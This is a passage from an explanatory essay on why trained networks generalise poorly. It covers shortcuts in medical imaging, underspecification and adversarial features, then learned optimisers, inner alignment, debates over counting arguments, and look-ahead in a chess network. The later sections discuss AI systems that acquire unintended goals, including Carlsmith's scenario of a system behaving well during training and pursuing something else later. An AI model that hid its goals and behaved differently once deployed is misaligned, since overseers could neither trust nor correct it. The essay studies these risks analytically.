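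Maier and colleagues have a better argument about the training data. An unrepresentative sample changes where the minimum is, whereas a limited architecture or a short search makes the minimum harder to reach. If nearly all the training pictures of insects show them on leaves, a network can learn to recognise leaves instead, and then fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. More pictures of insects on leaves would not help. Training also favours simple functions, which makes this kind of substitution more likely. Maier and colleagues also argue for a limit on optimising general-purpose systems, but that argument requires further premises about goals and control.

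### Many networks with the same score

A training process is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at the start of the epidemic and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, cases grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 if $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, but also if $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5% at the peak of the second. A program that fits the early counts perfectly may return either pair of values, depending on where its search starts.

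To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on about 300 million other pictures, and varied only the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out pictures, on artificially degraded ones and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

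| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pairs of copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

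Still, the differences in accuracy between copies are much smaller than the drop they all share. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 percentage points, and choosing the best of these seeds would have recovered at most a small part of that. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only a few of the networks that fit the data. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that seeds matter than that they are the main cause of failure.

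The variation can matter where the average hides it. Ten networks for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the starting weights of their last training stage. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth type. Another experiment used 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All of them were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time, but the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

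D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the network's purpose. An example of such a conflict is a collection of skin photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they suspected were cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that aren't visible in the photographs, so the best possible predictor for that collection has to use it. All well-trained networks will then have the same fault of relying on the ink. When the process is merely underspecified, a sound network may be among those that score equally well, but the scores can't be used to tell it from the others.

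### Which hospital took the X-ray

Ink marks are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not in general. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found another in chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained networks on 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were mostly inpatients, many of them too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling criteria were also broader, and an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

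Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both the NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both sources combined, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, gave 0.861.

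Within each hospital, the combined network did no better than a network trained there alone. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai, compared with 0.802 for the local network, and 0.733 at the NIH, compared with 0.750. A doctor choosing whom to treat first compares patients in the same hospital, so the overall AUC of 0.931 would have greatly overstated the network's usefulness for that decision.

A second network, trained to tell the hospitals apart, correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. But most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

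A pneumonia network may be able to recognise a hospital without using that information. To test whether networks use it, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share at each hospital varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
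| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Whether the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data had a higher AUC in Indiana than either local network, so pooling the data may even have helped there. The clearest harm was that testing on X-rays from the same hospitals made the combined network look much better than it was.

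### Features people cannot see

People can look for a metal token, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks also rely on patterns that predict the label well and are invisible to people. They proposed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) to explain why a tiny, deliberate change to a picture can make a network misclassify it.

For a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they treat a feature as a function $u(x)$ that assigns a number to each picture, such as how furry it looks. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robust if it still does after an opponent has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

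$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}[y\,u(x)]\ge\rho>0\qquad\quad\text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,u(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label. A pointed ear and a faint pattern of pixels lower the loss equally if they predict "cat" equally well.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether invisible features are useful by themselves. They took a picture from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and altered its pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then relabelled the picture "cat", although to a person it still plainly showed a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones.

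With new labels chosen at random, the new network was right on 63.3% of the test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In another version, every category got a fixed new label, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. A network that learned from what people can see would then have got almost every test picture wrong, but the new network was right on 43.7% of them. On a simplified version of ImageNet, it was right on 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

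The alterations may also have added a little visible evidence for the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding that this can explain a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. That evidence is a much weaker explanation for the version with fixed labels, where the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are, because features as useful as ordinary image content should also support good general-purpose representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) examines alterations that mislead a network without using predictive features, and attributes them to weaknesses in that network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. Their experiment still shows that a network can do well on held-out pictures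 using information that a person looking at them would miss.

### What larger models have changed

The networks in these experiments are old and small by 2026 standards, and some of their weaknesses soon became less severe. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. More training data helped more than new architectures did. The models still tended to get different pictures wrong than people did.

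More data does not help if it contains the same shortcut. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. These traces can predict what a picture shows, because people photograph different things in different ways. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. Compression settings are slightly more correlated with categories in the larger edition of ImageNet, which has about 21,000 categories, than in the usual one with 1,000. Networks trained on the larger edition were also more sensitive to the traces.

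To test whether the association causes the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings. They trained copies of ResNet-50 on datasets in which different shares of the pictures used their category's setting. As this share rose, the networks became more sensitive to compression, and also to traces of resizing and camera type, which the researchers had not manipulated. When the association was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed according to the same scheme. Engineers who split such a collection into training and test sets would therefore have seen accuracy improve.

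Similar experiments on 6.4 million captioned pictures from the web suggested that networks use camera settings in the same way. Randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and turning some grey during training made networks much less sensitive to both kinds of trace. This sensitivity partly explains why some networks are good at recognising AI-generated images, so whether to remove it depends on what the network is for.

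Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match pictures with text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to classify cars as city cars or country cars. The pictures were composites whose background and second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, may suggest the wrong answer. Sarridis and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on the group of pictures where it was least accurate. Three models that scored 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% respectively on their worst group of cars. Guessing between the two answers would score about 50%, well above the lowest of these results.

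Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet and 0.05 on the worst group of cars. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41. When only model size changed, the larger model averaged 4.2 percentage points lower on the worst group, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so size seems to have had no dependable effect rather than a harmful one. Carefully filtered training data seemed to help more. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two groups of models also differed in other ways, so filtering may not account for the whole gap.

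*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 misleading associations on 15 large models that answer questions about pictures, including some of the best at the time. The models often relied on these associations. Further training on artificial examples helped even with associations that were not in those examples, but lowered overall performance. Together these results suggest that larger and better-chosen data sets have made image models considerably more reliable, but that a higher ImageNet score is still poor evidence that a model ignores a particular shortcut.

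### What held-out accuracy supports

Held-out accuracy is good evidence for the limited claim that a network will have about the same average accuracy in use. This requires test cases that are independent, come from the same source as future cases and played no part in choosing the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 such cases give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the network is.

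A low error is enough for some purposes. A factory that photographs the same part with the same camera in the same light can use a network that relies on some oddity of the camera, as long as the camera stays in place. A shortcut causes trouble when the association behind it changes, or when a correct prediction based on it isn't useful.

A network that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the cases. Its average error also doesn't show which features it uses, because a random split puts the same shortcuts in both the training and the held-out data. Tsipras and colleagues found that networks used uniforms to identify spiked helmets. They studied only ImageNet's held-out pictures, which they could do because its creators had collected and labelled the training pictures in the same way.

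### Tests that expose shortcuts

Testing at a new site breaks associations particular to the old one. The results should include a separate figure for each hospital, since Zech and colleagues' combined figure hid how poorly the network performed within either one. The new site also needs enough patients with the disease. With 39 cases, the combined network's AUC in Indiana could plausibly have been from 0.745 to 0.885.

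Sometimes a network performs worse on new data even from the same site. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a network for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The second set covered a longer period that partly overlapped with the first. To investigate the drop, they retrained the network on the new data and also redrew the original training set 200 times.

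Testing a network on X-rays from a new hospital won't reveal a shortcut that works in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to look for the tube. It would do well on X-rays from almost anywhere, but might miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Engineers can check for this by testing the network separately on X-rays of patients with and without tubes.

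They can also alter something that should make no difference and see whether the prediction changes. For an X-ray, they might cover the metal token, compress the file differently or invert the colours. For a sentence, they might replace "he" with "she". Comparing each case with its altered version can reveal a problem that averages conceal, but somebody has to think of the alteration. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through the images that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines, one of which stored its pictures with inverted colours. Stojnić and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because training against compression traces also made networks less sensitive to other traces.

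Retraining a model with different random seeds can reveal problems without anyone having to guess which shortcut it learned. If several copies have the same held-out accuracy but disagree about X-rays from a new machine, training has not determined how the model reads those X-rays, and a doctor should not rely on any one copy. Repeating only the last stage of training makes this test practical for larger models, but it will miss differences that arise earlier. Agreement between the copies is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. Retraining with different seeds would not have revealed the problem with ink marks, and all 50 copies of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated pictures.

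An engineer who has trained ten copies of a network can keep the one that does best on the new site's patients or the altered X-rays, without losing ordinary accuracy if the ten are equal on that measure. But because the engineer used those cases to choose the network, the hospital needs new ones to measure how well it performs.

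## Whether the trained network itself pursues the objective

Training lowers a network's error, but the trained network doesn't necessarily try to keep its error low; the finished picture sorter, for example, doesn't try to do so.

Other networks may be different, particularly those that choose actions. Whether they pursue anything depends partly on what one means by optimising.

### Selecting and controlling

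The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), argues that people use "optimisation" for two different processes. A selection process can try any candidate, gets a score for each one, and is judged only by the candidate it finally returns. Training a network is selection, since it doesn't matter how badly the early weights performed. A controller gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to correct its course during a single flight using what its sensors detect, and each correction affects which later ones are possible.

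Selection and control also call for different evidence. In selection, the candidates and their scores are explicit, so an observer can compare the winner with a random candidate. A controller takes only one path, so an observer has to imagine the paths it didn't take to judge how well it did. A controller also doesn't have to contain a description of its target. Demski's example is a plant, which achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings although no part of it obviously represents what it achieves.

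Selection and control can be combined. A chess program controls a game, because its moves count and can't be taken back, but most chess programs choose each move by selection, examining many continuations and scoring them. Training a network to steer a robot uses selection to produce a controller. The trained pneumonia network seems to do neither, since it has no apparent procedure for comparing alternative answers and doesn't correct anything in response to results.

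Demski offers no formal definition and finds exceptions to each criterion. For instance, evolution is clearly selection, but it never ends with a final product.

### Learned optimisers

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser more narrowly. In that paper, an optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers, too, are generally products of optimisation and do not optimise anything themselves. Demski objects that this definition counts only selection, and so leaves out powerful controllers that contain no search.

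Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. The objective that guides its search is a learned goal in the strictest sense. They illustrate this with human evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced brains that search for ways to get food, company and comfort. Some people decide not to have children, even though this doesn't spread their genes. They warn that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny.

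A small model in the paper suggests when training might favour a learned optimiser. Suppose training can apply a total amount $P$ of optimisation, and the network will face $N$ kinds of situation that each need a completely different response. Giving the network the ability to do an amount $x$ of searching for itself uses up $f(x)$ of the total, and training spreads the rest over the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

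$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

More varied tasks favour learned optimisers, as an example with $P = 1{,}000$ and $f(x) = 50x$ shows. With 10 kinds of situation, each unit of search adds 1 to what each situation receives but takes away 5, so the best network does no searching and each situation receives 100. With 100 kinds, a unit of search still adds 1 but takes away only 0.5, so training should put everything into search, which gives each situation 20 instead of 10.

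The model assumes that work on one situation never helps with another, but deep networks routinely reuse features across tasks. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

They suggest several other influences on whether a network learns to search. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter to write down than the list of turns through one very long maze, so a training process that favours simple functions might find the general method even if it was trained only on that maze. Predicting people may also favour learned optimisers, because people pursue goals and a network that can model this might reuse the same machinery. Larger networks, and networks that can store intermediate results, have more room for a search procedure. Limiting the computing time per answer makes learned search less likely, and so does building a search program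 around the network, since the network then gains less from learning its own. Gradient descent must also reach the search procedure through small improvements, and a partly formed one may not improve the network's performance.

Most of these considerations make a learned optimiser unlikely in an ordinary image classifier, which does a narrow task with the same short computation for every picture. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with reinforcement learning and with systems more advanced than those of 2019. But they thought that if a simple network could learn to play chess well without a built-in search program, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

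### Outer and inner alignment

Outer alignment is agreement between the system's purpose and its training objective. Software trained to predict medical costs lacks outer alignment if the hospital wants to find the sickest patients, however well the training goes. Inner alignment is agreement between the training objective and the network's learned goal, so the question of inner alignment arises only if the network has such a goal.

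In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things would still navigate skilfully, but it would go to a red object instead of a door because its goal would no longer match the reward.

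Hubinger and colleagues express the problem as one optimisation inside another:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta$ for its behaviour, $O_{\text{base}}$ for the training objective and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ for the learned goal. The formula assumes that the network behaves optimally for its goal. Training scores only the behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour on the training cases receive the same score.

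A wrong goal can produce good behaviour for various reasons. A cleaning robot that seeks to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust will clean the floor until it finds a potted plant, and then it will vacuum up the soil. Another robot might seek to reduce the amount of matter in existence and mistakenly believe that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It would clean well until it acquired a better model of the world and then stop, so improving its abilities would make its behaviour worse.

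A shortcut is not necessarily a failure of inner alignment. A network that detects skin cancer from ink marks has learned the wrong feature, but it may have no goal. The red-seeking agent does have the wrong goal, yet it could get a perfect score throughout training.

Some authors use similar terms differently. Maier and colleagues mention "inner misalignment" as a name for the gap between the trained network and the function that would minimise the expected loss. Autor and colleagues define "internal alignment" as success in producing a model that does as well as possible on its given loss. Under either usage, even a simple network for predicting house prices would count as misaligned if its training stopped slightly early. Their measurements of excess loss are therefore not evidence that networks have unintended goals.

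### Whether a training signal becomes a goal

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell described the objective as "the constitution of the machine". Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks this way of speaking gets reinforcement learning wrong. Turner argues that reward changes the computations inside an agent, and that there is no reason to assume the agent will come to seek reward. Turner earlier wrote about reward functions as though they specified goals, and now considers that a serious mistake.

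The simplest form of policy gradient, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows what Turner means. After the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $r$, the algorithm changes each weight by

$$\Delta w=\eta\,r\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent gave to the action. Doubling the reward has exactly the same effect as doubling the step size $\eta$ for that one experience. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Those computations might concern doors, or the colour red, and need not concern reward.

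Supervised learning works similarly. With log loss and a yes-or-no target, the change is

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,(q-y)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

where $z$ is the network's score, $q$ the probability it gives and $y$ the label. Multiplying the loss on pneumonia cases by 99 is the same, in plain gradient descent, as using a step 99 times as large for those patients. The loss determines how the weights move and is then no longer needed. This part of Turner's objection carries over completely.

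The objection is, if anything, stronger for a supervised classifier. A game-playing agent's actions affect its later rewards, and its inputs may contain information about those rewards, so it could conceivably learn to seek reward. The pneumonia network never receives its loss as an input, and its answer for one patient does not affect the next patient or label. Nothing obvious would lead such a network to represent its loss, let alone act to reduce it.

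However, the loss is more informative about a supervised network's behaviour than a reward is about an agent's, because a label specifies the right answer, whereas a reward only rates the action the agent took. Someone who knows the labels and that the loss is low can predict the network's answers on similar cases quite well without supposing that it has a goal.

Turner's objection leaves open the possibility that a network could acquire the training signal as its goal. If some computation inside an agent did aim at reward, and was good at getting it, training would strengthen that computation too. Hubinger and colleagues never assumed that the network inherits the training objective, and their worry about inner alignment is that it might not. The two views differ more over whether a network is likely to have a definite objective at all.

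### Counting possible goals

If a trained network did have a goal, one might try to estimate which by counting the goals that fit its training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that, when the training cases cannot distinguish between many objectives, there are many more ways for a learned optimiser to have a wrong goal than the right one. Most learned optimisers that do well in training would then have goals that differ from the training objective in other cases. Maier and colleagues make a similar point about predictors, noting that far more functions fit a sample than are optimal for the whole distribution. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith examined a more alarming version of the argument, in which a great many different goals could give a capable system a reason to behave well during training and pursue something else later.

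Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, though they plainly can. Suppose there are 1,000 possible pictures, each showing a cat or a dog, and a network has learned the right labels for 900 of them. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label the other 100. If all were equally likely, the chance of getting at least 90 right would be less than one in ten quadrillion, yet real networks often do this well on pictures they have not seen. Counting the possibilities is informative only if there is reason to treat them as equally likely, and gradient descent provides none. Belrose and Pope also questioned the assumption that a network has a place for a goal, which training fills with one of many possible goals.

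Hubinger answered that their example should have counted settings of the weights, because many settings can produce the same function. In a network with 100 weights that can each take ten values, a function that needs particular values for 10 of the weights has $10^{90}$ settings, while one that needs them for 50 has $10^{50}$. A setting picked at random from those that fit the data is then overwhelmingly more likely to compute the first, simpler function, and real networks seem to behave roughly this way. Carlsmith's report had relied more on a looser argument, that if many kinds of goal would do well in training, people shouldn't dismiss the bad ones without a positive reason to think that training avoids them.

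Counting weights fixes the method but doesn't settle the conclusion, because nobody knows how many settings of a large network's weights would produce a network that pursues the intended goal, a different goal, or no goal. Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect that some wrong goals are simpler than the right one. For example, a brain can represent hunger and pain much more easily than the spread of its genes. But this is an argument about simplicity, and its strength depends on the case for each particular pair of goals.

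Belrose and Pope's example also has a weakness. Its unseen pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, but the worry about goals is about what happens when the source changes and the doors are no longer red. The pneumonia networks that relied on which hospital took the X-ray generalised well to new patients from the same hospitals and did worse elsewhere. Generalising to new data from the same source therefore refutes the crude counting argument, but it does not show that a learned goal would be the intended one.

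### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess provides a partial test of what Hubinger and colleagues expected. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), who include Russell, examined the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine combines this network with a search program. Jenner and colleagues tested the network without the search program, so it chose each move from a single pass over the board, and it still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

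The network was trained by supervised learning. Its targets came from searches that an earlier version of the engine had run, and the loss measured how far the network's move probabilities differed from the search's weighting of the moves. Strictly speaking, its training objective was to imitate a search, and winning mattered only because the search was designed to find winning moves.

Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, something about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

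The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares at each of its 15 layers. The researchers ran it on a slightly altered board, copied the numbers for one square at one layer, and inserted them into its run on the real board. If this made the right move much less probable, the replaced numbers must have contained information the network was using. Replacing the numbers for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers excluded the first move's destination and the altered square from the comparison, because those would matter anyway. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

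They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. It has 4,096 weights, each controlling how much information passes from one square to another. Setting the one weight linking those two squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. A simple classifier given only the network's internal numbers identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained copy of the network.

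This is strong evidence that the network computes with future moves in these puzzles. It doesn't show how common look-ahead is in ordinary positions, because Jenner and colleagues picked hard puzzles. They also tested only one line of play at a time, whereas a search in Hubinger's sense has to compare alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed the second limitation with 609 puzzles with alternative lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found effects of the fifth and seventh moves in a sequence, counting each player's moves separately, although the traces of the seventh were faint. The results varied a lot with the type of position, which suggests a collection of related mechanisms rather than a single general search procedure.

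In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) then found that the network often discards what its look-ahead finds. They worked out which move it would have chosen after each layer if the later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten solutions, 45.6% ended in checkmate. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same pattern on the forgotten puzzles as on the solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the forgotten puzzles.

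Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. The chosen move therefore usually neither lowered the loss nor improved the network's own estimate of its winning chances.

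Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. Sacrifices appeared in 87.3% of the forgotten solutions, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. Caution presumably helps in most games, and these positions had probably never come up in training. To test this explanation, they estimated which change in the network's internal numbers makes it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and applied that change at a late layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the best version of this change, it solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

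The chess network therefore contains something like the planning that Hubinger and colleagues anticipated, but planning is one of several influences on its moves. That is hard to reconcile with a single goal governing everything it does. More plausibly, the network learned whatever computations helped it match the targets, including some that conflict in unusual positions.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

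A network may also predict well without learning the principles behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network about the size of the chess network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It was trained to predict the next position from a sequence of positions of planets and their sun. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

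Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned to rely on Newton's law of gravitation, which generated all the data. They trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for simple formulas to find the law that best described its predictions.

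Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

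They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal next moves. But when they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. The original objective required only enough information about the board to work out which moves were legal, and the network seems to have learned roughly that much.

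These tests measure what a network learns easily from a little further training, which isn't quite the same as what it already computes. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked inside networks that predict orbits and traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Their network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols mean neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. That would have made it hard to calculate distances, and hence forces.

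Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data, a single planet in an elliptical orbit, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They varied how many past positions each network could use and measured how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from the network's internal numbers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

| What the researchers measured | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
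|---|---|---|
| Fit for the gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Fit for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Error in predicted positions | higher | lower |

A standard approximation to Newton's equation shows why two positions would encourage a network to calculate the force. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $GM$ a constant for the sun's pull, then

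$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network given only two positions has few other ways to predict the next one. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

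The networks had the same training objective, so the objective did not determine which method they learned. The ellipse method also gave the lower error, so an engineer choosing between the networks by their predictions would have picked the less Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force method would carry over to radically new situations. Their evidence is weaker than the chess evidence in one respect, because they did not alter the network's internal representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed. A linear formula can recover a quantity that the network never uses.

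None of these orbit predictors needs to have a goal. But Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions almost perfectly, and this did not show how poorly it would predict forces. Similarly, a low loss alone is poor evidence of what a network pursues, if it pursues anything.

### What would show that a network has a goal

Any system's behaviour maximises some objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A claim that a system has a goal is therefore worth making only if it predicts something that a description of the system's past behaviour does not.

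Researchers who suspect that the maze agent seeks red things can test this in new situations. They can put a red object in one corner and a blue door in another, and predict where the agent will go. They can also block its usual route. An agent with a goal should find another way to the same place, whereas one with a fixed habit will probably run into the obstacle or wander. One success might be luck, so the test needs many different obstacles and layouts. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it in an unfamiliar maze.

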